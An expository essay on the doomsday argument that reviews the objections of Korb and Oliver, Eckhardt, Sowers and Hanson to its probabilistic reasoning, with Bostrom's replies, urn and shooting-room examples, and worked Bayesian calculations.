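# Objections to the doomsday argument by Korb and Oliver, Eckhardt, Sowers and Hanson

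## The argument the critics attacked

The doomsday argument uses probability to conclude, from a person's place in the order of all human births, that humanity is more likely to end early than the ordinary evidence about wars, plagues and asteroids would suggest. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie set it out in print in 1989 and continued to defend it, at greatest length in his book *The End of the World* (1996), so philosophers usually call it the Carter-Leslie argument.

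Most people who encounter the doomsday argument think it must contain a mistake, but they disagree about where. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has answered many of the critics, estimated in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* (2002) that he had come across more than a hundred objections, many of them inconsistent with one another. William Eckhardt, Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, Robin Hanson and George Sowers published objections to different steps of the argument between 1993 and 2002.

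### Two urns

The doomsday argument is usually introduced with a game with balls, which Bostrom (1996) described in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. Two big urns stand in front of you. One holds ten balls and the other a million, and the balls in each are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. You don't know which urn is which. Without looking, you draw one ball from the urn on the left, and it has a 7 on it.

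The left urn is almost certainly the small one. A random draw produces number 7 one time in ten if the urn holds ten balls, and one time in a million if it holds a million. So the ball you drew was 100,000 times more likely to turn up if the urn was small.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in, converts that into a figure. It is easiest to use with odds:

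posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before you take the evidence into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true, and the likelihood ratio is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by the other's. Here the prior odds are 1 to 1, because you had no idea which urn was which. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 100,000 gives posterior odds of 100,000 to 1 for the small urn, a probability of about 99.999%.

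Bostrom argues that the draw favors the small urn because it is much more likely with that urn than with the big one. This is his answer to the possible objection that the draw can't mean much, since every ball in the big urn has a tiny chance of coming out. Any ball numbered 11 or above would have ruled out the small urn, so a lower number must make the small urn more probable. The exact number doesn't matter either. Suppose you learn only that the ball is numbered between 1 and 10. That was certain with the small urn and had a probability of 1 in 100,000 with the big one, so the ratio is the same as before.

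### From balls to births

The doomsday argument replaces the balls with people and the two urns with two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live. FEW is the hypothesis that the total is 200 billion, and MANY is the hypothesis that it is 200 trillion. Your birth rank is your position in the order of all human births, which the papers in this dispute take to be about 60 billion. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* gives a higher count, about 117 billion births up to 2022, but it depends heavily on guesses about prehistory.

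The calculation with the balls worked because you picked one at random, but nobody drew you from an urn, so the argument about births needs an assumption to replace the random draw. Leslie's loose version was that, without evidence to the contrary, you should prefer to think of your own position as fairly typical. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, made this more precise with the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the actual observers in some set, called your reference class. For now, we take the reference class to be all humans and assume there is no other intelligent life.

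If N humans will ever live, the self-sampling assumption gives you a probability of 1/N of having any particular rank from 1 to N, and no chance of a rank above N. The likelihoods follow:

- if FEW is true, the probability of being number 60 billion is 1 in 200 billion;
- if MANY is true, it is 1 in 200 trillion.

The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,000 in favour of FEW. (Putting 117 billion in place of 60 billion changes nothing here, since both ranks fall below both totals.)

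Bostrom's example gives FEW, the hypothesis that the total is small, a prior of 5%. A fairly optimistic person might reach that figure by considering risks such as nuclear war and asteroids, but not birth rank. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 1,000 makes the odds 1,000 to 19, so the optimist must now give FEW a probability of 1,000/1,019, or about 98%.

The calculation is the same with more than two hypotheses. You discard every total smaller than your rank, divide the prior of each remaining total by that total, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The division penalizes larger totals in proportion to their size.

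### Why anyone would reason this way

Apart from the prior and the self-sampling assumption, that calculation is just arithmetic, so the argument depends on the assumption. Bostrom defended it with imaginary cases. In one of them, the world consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells and a prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, and no prisoner can see the outside of their own. It seems that each prisoner should think their cell is blue with 90% probability, whether or not anyone assigned the prisoners to cells at random, because ninety of the hundred would win if they all bet on blue.

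A second case is closer to the doomsday argument. A machine creates one person in cell 1 and then flips a fair coin. It stops if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads it also creates one person in each of cells 2 to 100. You wake up in a cell, knowing all this, and then learn that you are in cell 1. This was certain if the coin landed tails, but if it landed heads, the probability was 1 in 100, assuming you reason by self-sampling. So your confidence in tails should rise from 50% to about 99%. Anyone who accepts this reasoning treats their own position in the world as evidence about how many people are in it, which the doomsday argument also requires.

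Bostrom also defended the self-sampling assumption with an argument from cosmology. Some cosmological theories describe a universe so large that every possible observation occurs somewhere in it. If the only evidence were that somebody observed a certain value, no such theory could fail a test. Cosmologists do test these theories, and the self-sampling assumption is one way to explain how they can, because under it a theory does badly when only a small fraction of its observers would see what we see.

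These cases make the assumption look reasonable, but they don't quite show that it applies to birth ranks. The prisoner doesn't know the cell number at first and then learns it, whereas you have known roughly when you were born for as long as you have thought about such things. Bostrom's early answer was that the timing is irrelevant, and that what matters is whether you had ever taken the fact fully into account. Later, in *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, he conceded that there was a gap. To compel a sceptic to accept the conclusion, a believer would have to describe a situation in which the sceptic knows everything relevant about humanity's prospects but nothing about their own birth rank, and would accept self-sampling. Bostrom tried one such story, with a million alien species, and found that it failed. He left the problem unresolved for people who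 aren't already inclined to accept the argument.

The urn analogy may also misrepresent Carter's own argument. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* gives a more complicated version, drawn from Carter's published work on related questions, and treats the balls-and-urns presentation as far too pessimistic. But the critics were mostly answering Leslie and Bostrom, so the urn analogy is the right target for their objections.

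### A shift in probability

The 98% is easy to misread as a forecast. Leslie insisted that the argument supports only a probability shift, a change from prior to posterior, and that where you end up depends on where you began. Keep the likelihood ratio at 1,000 and vary the prior:

| Prior for FEW | Posterior for FEW |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.001% | 1% |

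Someone who began with one chance in 100,000 for FEW would raise its probability about a thousandfold and still think it very unlikely. According to Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, Leslie put the prior risk of extinction within 200 years at about 5% and still gave humanity a 70% chance of colonising the galaxy. The two-hypothesis calculation, starting from 5%, would leave only 2% for MANY, so Leslie can't have treated it as a prediction. He saw the argument as a reason to take more care over nuclear weapons and risky physics experiments.

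The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a different version in *Nature* in 1993, and it does yield a forecast. Gott assumed that we are at a random point in the sequence of all human births, so there is a 95% probability that we are in neither the first nor the last 2.5% of them. After 60 billion births, this means that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion are still to come, at that probability. Bostrom rejected this version because it uses no empirical prior and so leaves out everything else we know about the dangers.

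### Who counts, and whether existing counts

"All humans" is a convenient reference class, but its boundaries are unclear. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes a character, Alice, who can run the calculation once for *Homo sapiens* and once for the wider genus *Homo*. Her birth rank is larger in the second, and the two calculations concern the survival of different groups. The same problem arises for future generations. Hanson (1998), in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, observed that humanity could end without any catastrophe if our descendants became too different to count as human. Believers in the argument often choose a broader class, something like all intelligent creatures, for which a small total really would be bad news.

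A separate reply keeps the self-sampling step but adds a second rule, the self-indication assumption. Under this rule, your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. MANY has a thousand times as many people as FEW, so your existence favours it by a factor of 1,000. Your birth rank favours FEW by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and the probability of FEW stays at 5%.

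### The order of the exchanges

Eckhardt was the first of these critics. His paper "Probability Theory and the Doomsday Argument", published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1993, attacked the claim that a person is like a random draw. Leslie replied in the same issue. Eckhardt returned to the same step in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1997, using Leslie's shooting-room puzzle. In this puzzle, as *The shooting-room paradox and conditionalizing on measurably challenged sets* summarises it, any one player's death depends on an event with a 1 in 36 chance, yet 90% of the players die.

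Korb and Oliver published "A Refutation of the Doomsday Argument" in *Mind* in April 1998. They doubted that one observation could support so much, and they objected to how believers choose their hypotheses and priors. Hanson, an economist, dated his essay 27 August of that year. He objected to the list of possibilities over which a believer spreads the prior. He had been debating the argument with Bostrom on a mailing list, and three days later he left the debate with a message titled *Doomsday Closing Argument*.

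Bostrom answered Korb and Oliver in *Mind* in 1999. He sorted their remarks into five objections and rejected them all, and they responded in the same volume with a three-page *Comment on Nick Bostrom's 'the doomsday argument is alive and kicking'*. In *Mind* in 2002, Sowers attacked the assumption Eckhardt had targeted, arguing that a birth rank can't be a random sample because it is tied to when a person lives. Bostrom also replied to Sowers, in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*.

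Bostrom does not accept the doomsday argument himself. He thinks it is inconclusive, and he answered the critics because he thought they had rejected it for bad reasons. A successful reply from him therefore removes an objection without establishing the argument's conclusion. The dispute continues. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (October 2026) argues that knowing one's birth rank only rules out total numbers of humans smaller than that rank, and Sowers said much the same in 2002.

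## Korb and Oliver on track records, single samples and priors

### A record of 501 to 499

In *A refutation of the Doomsday Argument* (1998), Korb and Oliver began with a minimum standard for any method of reasoning from evidence. Under their targeting-truth principle, a good method should do better than a coin flip at reaching the truth in the actual world. They then imagined a population that dies out after exactly 1,000 people, each of whom guesses that the total will be at most twice their own birth rank. The first 499 people guess too low and the other 501 are right, which Korb and Oliver called "a lousy track record".

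Bostrom replied that 501 out of 1,000 is still better than a coin, but his main point was about the choice of guess. "At most twice my rank" is the boldest claim that a believer in the argument would accept at even odds, so nobody should expect to gain much by betting on it. More cautious guesses do far better in the same population:

| Guess about the total | Right | Wrong | Confidence in the guess |
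|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 times my rank | 501 | 499 | 50% |
| At most 3 times my rank | 667 | 333 | 67% |
| At most 30 times my rank | 967 | 33 | 97% |

The last column shows how confident you would be in each guess under Gott's version of the argument, which uses no empirical prior. These confidence levels match the success rates almost exactly. Claims you hold with 50% confidence should be right about half the time. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on each of a thousand days and it rains on 501 of them, the forecasts were well calibrated.

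Korb and Oliver defended the objection in *Comment on Nick Bostrom's 'the doomsday argument is alive and kicking'*. They pointed out that a larger population can make the advantage over guessing arbitrarily small. With a million people, for example, the guess is right 500,001 times and wrong 499,999 times. But a 50% claim should have a success rate that gets closer to 50%.

They also compared believers to the victims of a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. Such a person can stay out of trouble by refusing some of the bets, but the beliefs that made the bets look fair are still faulty. In the same way, they argued, it doesn't help believers that they can turn down the even-odds bet and take only the safer ones. Bostrom answered in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that the victim of a Dutch book is certain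 to lose money, whereas the believers in this example should expect to gain a little. (He gives the page of their remark as 501, but the comment runs from page 551 to page 553.)

Bostrom wins this exchange, but the track record doesn't give his side much support either. All 499 mistakes belong to the earliest people. Bostrom accepts that a Cro-Magnon who used the doomsday argument would have been badly wrong, but he replies that if everyone guesses that they are not in the first tenth of all humans, 90% will be right. That is a good reason to make the guess if you are willing to count yourself as one of all those people, with no idea which. The self-sampling assumption allows this, but a critic who rejects the assumption won't be persuaded by the 90% figure.

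### Dying before the end of the article

In a footnote, Korb and Oliver applied the argument to a single life, an idea that Bostrom credits to the mathematician Jean-Paul Delahaye. They numbered the minutes of a reader's life, starting with the one in which the reader first realised that the argument might apply to it. A reader who has just realised this is in minute 1, which would be remarkably early if millions of minutes were to follow. Korb and Oliver concluded that "you should expect to die before you finish reading this article".

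Bostrom first answered that Korb and Oliver had left out the prior. A healthy person has an extremely small chance of dying in the next half-hour, and even a considerable shift would leave that chance small.

This answers what Korb and Oliver wrote, but it is weaker than it looks. Suppose your chance of dying within the half-hour is one in ten million, and that otherwise you will live another 40 years, or about 21 million minutes. The probability of being in minute 1 is 1 in 30 if you have 30 minutes left and 1 in 21 million if you have 40 years. The likelihood ratio is about 700,000, which raises the probability of death within the half-hour to between 6% and 7%. You still shouldn't expect to die before the end of the article, but it would be absurd to believe the risk is 6%, so a believer in the doomsday argument needs a reason to reject the shift altogether.

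Bostrom replied first that Korb and Oliver had assumed a reference class made up only of moments at which someone is aware of the doomsday argument. His second and main reply was the no-outsider requirement, under which anyone who treats themselves as a random sample must not leave out anyone who belongs in the reference class.

He explained the requirement with an example about alien civilisations. Suppose you know that the universe contains a million small civilisations, of 200 billion people each, and a million large ones, of 200 trillion each. Humanity is one of them, but you don't know whether it is small or large. The starting probability that humanity is small is again 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The calculation then has two steps.

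1. You are a human. If you are a random sample from everyone in the universe, you are 1,000 times more likely to belong to any particular large civilisation than to any particular small one. Being human therefore favours a large humanity by 1,000 to 1, and the odds of a small one fall to 1 to 19,000.
2. You are early, among the first 200 billion humans. This is certain if humanity is small and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if it is large. The odds go back to 1 to 19.

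The probability ends at 5%, where it began. The doomsday argument consists of the second step alone, and it gives the wrong answer here because it ignores all the aliens. (The cancellation does not need the self-indication assumption, because the number of people in the universe is the same whichever kind of civilisation humanity turns out to be.)

When the argument is applied to a single life, the outsiders are the moments in other people's lives. We know those people exist and roughly how long they live, so the same cancellation removes the shift towards an early death. Bostrom's *FAQ* on the doomsday argument gives the same answer for a one-year-old prodigy who calculates that she will almost certainly be dead by 40.

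This answers the objection, but it also shows that the doomsday argument would add nothing if we had a table of how long civilisations last, like the tables we have of how long people live. Bostrom says that merely suspecting there are aliens does not have this effect, because the cancellation depends on knowing what proportion of their civilisations are small. Without that knowledge, our early position would be evidence that small civilisations are more common than we thought, and so that ours is more likely to be small. Leslie rejected the no-outsider requirement altogether, which Bostrom thought was a mistake.

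### What a single observation can do

Statisticians don't usually trust a sample of one, and Korb and Oliver called it "catastrophically" small. They argued that the prior will dominate the result whatever the sample is, unless someone imposes "extreme artificial constraints" on the list of hypotheses. They accepted the calculation with two urns, but thought it worked only because there were two.

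A version with ten urns shows this is wrong. The urns hold 10 balls, 100 balls, 1,000 balls and so on, up to 10 billion. You pick an urn at random, draw one ball, and it is number 7. The probability that you picked the smallest urn was 10% before the draw and is 90% after it. One ball can also favour a smaller urn over a larger one without limit, because the likelihood ratio grows with every ball you add to the larger urn.

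Bostrom pointed out that a single observation can make a hypothesis almost certain even if it has the lowest prior on a list of any length. The prior only has to be above zero, and the observation has to be improbable enough on all the other hypotheses. His example was discovering that your birth rank is 200 billion, which would immediately rule out every smaller total number of humans.

That refutes what Korb and Oliver said, but it doesn't show how much our own birth rank should change our beliefs about the total. (Bostrom's example also favours larger totals, the opposite of what a doomsday argument needs, because it rules out the small ones.) A rank of 60 billion favours FEW over MANY by 1,000 to 1, but it favours a total of 200 billion over 201 billion by only half a percent. The effect of a birth rank therefore depends on how widely your prior is spread over the possible totals.

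Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, revived the objection in a stronger form and concluded that one sample gives only a lower limit on the total. He compared totals between 10¹¹ and 10¹² with totals between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸, and he treated every individual total as equally probable in advance, with no upper limit. The likelihood for each total N is 1/N, and these likelihoods add up to about 2.3 in either range, so he judged the two ranges equally likely.

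But the higher range contains a million times as many totals as the lower one, so if every total is equally probable, the higher range starts out a million times more probable. If the two ranges end up equally probable, the birth rank has shifted the odds by a factor of a million. Lampton missed this because he added up the likelihoods within each range instead of averaging them to get the probability of the evidence given that range. His prior also isn't a valid probability distribution, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1.

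Bradley and Fitelson (2003), in *Monty Hall, Doomsday and confirmation*, restate the doomsday argument in a way that avoids the dispute about priors. Suppose the universe will contain one, two or three people in total, and you learn that you are number 2. To conclude that a total of two is now more probable than a total of three, you need to know the priors. If all three totals were equally probable at first, a total of two now has probability 3/5 and a total of three has 2/5. But you can instead ask which total the evidence supports more strongly, measuring support by how many times its probability has gone up. The answer then doesn't depend on the priors. It requires only that any given birth rank becomes less likely as the total gets larger, which is a weaker assumption than self-sampling. Bradley and Fitelson note that the philosopher Elliott Sober thinks even this assumption has implausible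 consequences.

### Adding more possibilities

The most mathematical of the five objections is about the list of hypotheses. Korb and Oliver wrote that if the expected size of the human population seems uncomfortably small, we can increase it as much as we like "simply by considering larger hypothesis spaces". In their example, your birth rank is 60 billion, and the total number of humans can be 1 billion, 2 billion and so on up to 2,048 billion, with the same prior for each total.

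The rank rules out everything below 60 billion and leaves 1,989 possible totals. If that is all you learn from it, the expected total is the average of the ones that remain:

(60 + 2,048) / 2 = 1,054 billion

The doomsday argument also divides the probability of each total by the total itself. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, give general formulas for both averages. With equal priors, the second one is the number of remaining totals divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

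1,989 / (1/60 + 1/61 + … + 1/2,048) = 1,989 / 3.539 = 562 billion

So the argument reduces the expected total by 47%. Bostrom slightly understated his own case when he put the reduction at "over 43%". He compared the new expected total, 562 billion, with 994 billion, which is the original expected number of people still to be born and leaves out the 60 billion already born. The doomsday argument reduces the expected number still to be born from 994 billion to 502 billion, or by about half.

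A change in the average also shows only part of the change in risk. In this example, the probability that the total will be no more than 200 billion rises from 7% to 34%.

Korb and Oliver are right that the expected total rises when you allow larger totals. But the reduction caused by the doomsday argument gets bigger as well:

| Largest total allowed (billions) | Expected total before the argument | Expected total after it | Reduction |
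|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,054 | 562 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 5,030 | 1,940 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 13,500 | 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 103,000 | 79% |

In the bottom row, where the limit is a million billion, the probability of a total no larger than 200 billion rises from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 8. Extending the list doesn't remove the shift. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, a mailing-list message to Hanson, had already pointed out that the ratio of the two averages grows without bound, in line with the logarithm of the largest total allowed. The growth is slow, however, and the expected total falls by a factor of ten only once the limit reaches roughly 30 billion billion people.

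Bostrom also made the simpler objection that if a longer list of possible populations could show we are safe, it would count against every prediction of disaster, including those that have nothing to do with birth ranks. Anyone who feared nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis could have eased that fear just by considering larger populations. The prior has to come from evidence about actual dangers, and a believer in the doomsday argument should use the same prior as everybody else. Bostrom thought equal priors approximated it poorly. A total between 100 and 200 billion seems much more probable than one between 10²⁰ and 10²⁰ plus 100 billion, although both ranges contain the same number of totals.

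Still, the objection is partly right. Kopf and colleagues proved that the argument lowers the expected total unless only one total is possible or the averages are infinite, but they also found that the size of the drop depends on the shape of the prior. They looked at priors proportional to 1/Nˢ up to some very high limit, where a larger s makes large totals less probable. If s is well above 2, the expected total is already close to the number of people born so far, so the argument makes little difference. If s is clearly negative, larger totals are more probable, and the expected total stays near the upper limit with or without the argument. The drop is large only for values of s in between, and the argument turns a distant expected end into a near one only when s is between 1 and 2.

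A believer who wants to say how long humanity has left must defend a prior, and people's priors differ widely. In his *FAQ*, Bostrom said his was fairly close to the two-urn picture. He expected molecular nanotechnology within the coming century, and thought it would either destroy us or lead to large-scale space colonisation, after which humanity would be much harder to wipe out. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, at first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, then raised it to 40% because of the doomsday argument. That multiplies the odds by about 13, far less than the factor of 1,000 in the example with FEW and MANY. Believers can use the argument to decide which way to shift their estimates, but Korb and Oliver were right that they can't get a date from it.

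### Genes and birth order

Near the end of their paper, Korb and Oliver called the argument's sampling assumption, that each person is a uniform random selection from the whole species, "beyond far fetched". Our bodies have a nearly fixed place in the order of evolution, and nobody's DNA could have come before that of their ancestors.

Bostrom agreed about the DNA but denied that it mattered. If you could read a person's birth rank from their genome, you would have a second way of finding it out, besides looking at a calendar. This would add nothing if you already knew the rank. Bostrom could also have estimated his own rank from the fact that he wore contact lenses, which showed that he was living after 1900.

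He also borrowed a case from Leslie. An experiment produces two batches of people, many centuries apart: three people of one sex and 5,000 of the other. You are one of these people and know that you are female, but you don't know which sex the large batch is. It seems reasonable to bet that it is female. If everyone in the experiment bets that the large batch is of their own sex, 5,000 people win and three lose. If they all refuse to infer anything from their sex because their genes determined it, and guess at random instead, about half of them lose.

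This is a good answer to the objection as Korb and Oliver put it. Every woman in the experiment had to be female because of her genes, but she can still use her sex as evidence about the batch sizes. People with different genes, born centuries apart, can belong to the same reference class.

Bostrom needs more than this experiment to reach the doomsday argument, though. The experiment produces 5,003 people whichever sex gets the large batch, so the total is the same under both hypotheses, whereas it differs between FEW and MANY. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption can therefore make Leslie's bet and still reject the doomsday shift. As Bostrom admitted, the case also leaves the reference class open, since it works equally well if the class is everyone in the experiment, all humans or all intelligent beings.

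An earlier draft of Bostrom's reply concedes that the doomsday argument fails under some reference classes. Suppose the right reference class is everyone who ever thinks about the argument, and there is good evidence that only people alive around the end of the twentieth century will do so. Then everyone in the class has a birth rank below 100 billion, whether humanity ends soon or goes on to a million trillion people. Your low rank is equally likely in both cases, so it isn't evidence for either. Lampton argued similarly that we met the argument at this point in history because writing and mathematics had developed far enough, which has nothing to do with how many people come later. On Bostrom's reasoning, Lampton's point would block the shift toward early extinction only if later generations stopped thinking about the argument and the reference class excluded them.

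## Eckhardt and Sowers on whether a person is a random sample

Korb and Oliver spent only a few lines on the idea that a person is like a random draw, but Eckhardt mainly argued against it. People get their birth ranks in the order they are born, and he thought nothing in this process justifies treating your rank as a random number between 1 and the total number of people who will ever live.

Eckhardt proposed a token dispenser in place of the urn. *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* (Franceschi, 2009) compares it with Leslie's model. The dispenser ejects numbered tokens in order, one a minute, until it has ejected either 50 (early doom) or 100 (late doom). Token number 5 comes out in the fifth minute either way, so someone who sees it learns only that there were at least five tokens.

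Eckhardt also asked how a random selection made today could give the right weight to people who are not yet born. Franceschi illustrated the difficulty with an urn that holds ten numbered balls. If a coin lands heads, 990 more will be added later. Suppose you draw now and get number 5. You could not have drawn any of the later balls, so the probability of getting number 5 was 1 in 10 whichever way the coin lands, and your draw is no evidence about the coin.

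A believer in the doomsday argument can accept both results and still deny that they apply to us, because we watch the dispenser from outside but are ourselves among the births. Eckhardt needed a case in which the person reasoning is one of the numbered items, and Leslie had already invented one.

### The shooting room

In Leslie's version of the game, the losers die. Eckhardt's 1997 version, quoted in McCutcheon's *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room*, replaces the shooting with a $100 bet. A group of people enter a room and bet that a pair of fair dice will not come up double six. If they win, they leave, and ten times as many people come in to make the same bet. The first double six ends the game, and everyone in the room at that point loses.

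A player's risk of losing is just under 3%, the chance of throwing a double six (1 in 36). But the last group is always more than nine times as large as all the earlier groups together, so at least 90% of the people who ever play will lose. The house can truthfully announce this before the game begins.

Eckhardt put the chance of losing at 1/36. He argued that if someone about to bet were a random sample from all players, that person would have a more than 90% chance of losing, and fair dice don't produce double sixes that often. Someone about to bet shouldn't assume they are a typical player, because before the throw they have only a 3% chance of ending up among the 90% who lose.

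It is easier to see how the two figures fit together if the house limits the game to three rounds, with 1, 10 and 100 players. Three throws of a pair of dice can come out in 46,656 equally likely ways. If each happens once, the results are:

| How the game ends | Games | Players | Losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double six in round 1 | 1,296 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Double six in round 2 | 1,260 | 13,860 | 12,600 |
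| Double six in round 3 | 1,225 | 135,975 | 122,500 |
| No double six | 42,875 | 4,759,125 | 0 |
| All games | 46,656 | 4,910,256 | 136,396 |

Exactly 1/36 of the players lose. About 92% of the games have no loser. In the games that end in a loss, 136,396 of the 151,131 players lose, which is 90%. So a player who knows only that their game ended in a loss has a 90% chance of having lost. That figure doesn't apply to someone about to bet, because only 3% of players are in a game that ends in a loss.

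Raising the limit doesn't change this. With a limit of 100 rounds, only 6% of games avoid a double six, but those games are so large that they still contain 97% of the players over many games.

Without a limit, the expected number of players is infinite and every game eventually ends in a loss, so no lossless games bring the figure down to 1/36. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock, in *The shooting-room paradox and conditionalizing on measurably challenged sets*, showed that 1/36 is still correct if you use a standard probability distribution over people's places in the queue. But no standard distribution makes every place in an infinite queue equally likely. When they used a non-standard one that does, they had to say that, given that you play, the game has only a 5 in 162 chance of ever ending. That is about 3%, the same as in the games with a limit, even though a game without a limit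 is certain to end.

McCutcheon thought this only moved the paradox elsewhere, and doubted that the paradox has a straightforward solution. It arises only when the expected number of players is infinite. If players win on a double six and lose otherwise, a game has about 1.35 players on average and the puzzle disappears. McCutcheon also objected to Eckhardt's remark that you can consider yourself random once the game is over. If a player knows that she will later be 90% confident of having lost, and she expects no other news, she should already be that confident. This problem doesn't arise if the game is limited to three rounds, because she will probably learn that nobody lost.

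In *Paradoxes in Probability Theory* (2012), Eckhardt returned to the game, which he now called the betting crowd, and traced startling claims about human destiny to the same faulty reasoning about bets.

### Does it matter whether the dice are truly random?

Applying the doomsday argument directly to the game creates a problem for the argument. Suppose the players in the three-round game are the only people who will ever live, and the first player knows that she is first. There will be 1 player if the first throw is a double six, 11 if the game ends in the second round, and 111 otherwise. Under self-sampling, her probability of being player number 1 is 1, 1/11 or 1/111 in these three cases. Combining those likelihoods with the odds on the dice raises the probability that the first throw will be a double six from 3% to 72%, even though the dice are fair and nobody has thrown them yet.

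Leslie didn't accept conclusions like this one. He held that a player's probability of losing depends on whether the dice are truly indeterministic. If they are, there is no fact yet about how many people will play, and a player should put that probability at 1/36. If the outcome was fixed all along, there is a definite set of players, most of whom lose, so a player should expect to lose.

This reply creates a problem for the doomsday argument, because the human future may be indeterministic too. In *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument* (1997), Leslie admitted that the argument is weaker if there is no suitably guaranteed "fact of the matter" about how many humans will ever have lived. He thought it could still give us reason to doubt that a long future "is as good as determined". In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008), he wrote that in a non-deterministic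 world such reasoning "may prove unable to deliver a strongly pessimistic conclusion". The more our survival depends on chance events that haven't happened yet, the more this concession weakens the argument.

Bostrom did not make the same exception. In *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, he considered a case where a quantum event determines whether the total number of people is 200 billion or 200 trillion, each with an objective chance of 50%. He wrote that learning your birth rank should still make you highly confident that the total is not 200 trillion.

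Hanson (1996), in *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, agreed that 1/36 was right and called the game an explicit counterexample to the doomsday argument. But he dismissed Leslie's explanation in terms of "non-determinism" as "just sloppy thinking". He seems right about that. Suppose someone throws the dice in advance and seals the results in an envelope. The number of players is then already settled, but the counts in the table are the same as before. A player who thought 1/36 was correct has no obvious reason to switch to 90%.

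Hanson thought the important difference was that the players know the odds on the dice, while we don't know the odds of human extinction. He suggested a variant in which the game ends either on a double six or on any double. The two rules are equally likely, and the players don't know which one applies. He left the details to his readers, but they are easy to work out for the three-round game.

- On average there are 105.2 players under the double-six rule and 78.8 under the any-double rule. If you know only that you are a player, and you count all players equally, the probability of the double-six rule rises from 50% to 57%.
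- You then see that you are alone in the room, so this must be round 1. Round 1 takes place under both rules, and the probability of the double-six rule goes back to 50%.

Finding that you are early makes the riskier rule more probable, as Leslie would expect, but this only cancels the earlier shift towards the safer rule. This is how the self-indication assumption cancels the doomsday argument. Someone who self-samples without that assumption starts with a 50% probability for the any-double rule and raises it to 83% on seeing the empty room.

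Eckhardt's game is an unfair model of the human future in one respect, because it fixes the odds that we are supposed to learn about from a birth rank. It shows that you can know that 90% of the people in your population meet a disaster without having a 90% chance of meeting it yourself, but it doesn't show that a low birth rank is no evidence when the odds are unknown.

### Counting balls against the clock

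Sowers put the objection in terms of time. In the thought experiment that Bostrom quotes, your boss asks you whether an urn holds ten balls or a million. You take the balls out one by one and count them. A minute or two later, when you have counted seven, the boss comes back and wants an answer. All you can say is that the urn holds at least seven.

Sowers argued that a birth rank of 60 billion likewise shows only that at least 60 billion people will ever have been born. That is certain under both FEW and MANY, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a prior of 5% for FEW stays at 5%. He thought the doomsday argument wrongly ignored the link between rank and time. You can get a seven only after it is too late to get a four and before it is possible to get a ten, whereas a random sample requires every result to be equally probable whenever you take it.

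Bostrom replied that nobody thinks a "time-traveling quantum stork" delivers people to random dates. He compared self-sampling to reasoning about a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If you know that 30% of people have it and you haven't been tested, you should be 30% confident that you have it, even though nobody picked you at random. Self-sampling may still be wrong for birth ranks, but the lack of a random selection process doesn't show that it is.

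A link with time doesn't prevent a probability shift either. Franceschi described a device that secretly picks a random ball from an urn of either 10 or 1,000 numbered balls, then ejects the balls in order, one a second, until it reaches the one it picked. If it stops at number 5, the smaller urn is 100 times more likely to have produced that result, even though the balls came out in order.

The doomsday shift depends on how the stopping point is related to the total. Bostrom pointed out that Sowers hadn't said how the boss decides when to return. If he is equally likely to return at any count up to the number of balls in the urn, the shift reappears. Sowers presumably meant that the boss's return has nothing to do with the size of the urn. Suppose that you count one ball a minute, and that the boss is equally likely to return in any of the next million minutes. He is certain to find you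 still counting if the urn holds a million balls, but the chance is only 10 in a million if it holds ten. The interruption therefore favours the big urn by 100,000 to 1. A count of seven favours the small urn by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

So Sowers was right that there is no shift in his example, but the interruption has the same effect there as your existence does under the self-indication assumption. In *Sorting out the anti-doomsday arguments* (2007), Adams reduced Sowers's thought experiment to a probability model and found it identical to one the philosopher Dennis Dieks had already developed. Adams denied that the thought experiment shows a living person is not a random sample, and he left the doomsday argument unresolved because philosophers dispute Dieks's refutation. In his *Preprint archive*, Bostrom calls Dieks a "closet supporter" of the self-indication assumption,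 but admits that Dieks would vigorously deny it.

### "My rank is n"

Sowers gave a separate reason for setting both likelihoods at 1. He claimed that, in the doomsday case, "my rank is n" is equivalent to "there are at least n persons who will ever have existed". Bostrom answered that the first statement implies the second, but the second doesn't imply the first. At least one person has existed, but it doesn't follow that you are the first. The doomsday argument relies on the extra information in "my rank is n", so Sowers can't discard it without begging the question.

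Bostrom is right about the logic, but his point alone doesn't produce a shift. The extra information favours FEW only if having rank n is less probable when more people exist, and the self-sampling assumption adds that premise. Sowers could accept the distinction between the two statements and still reject the assumption.

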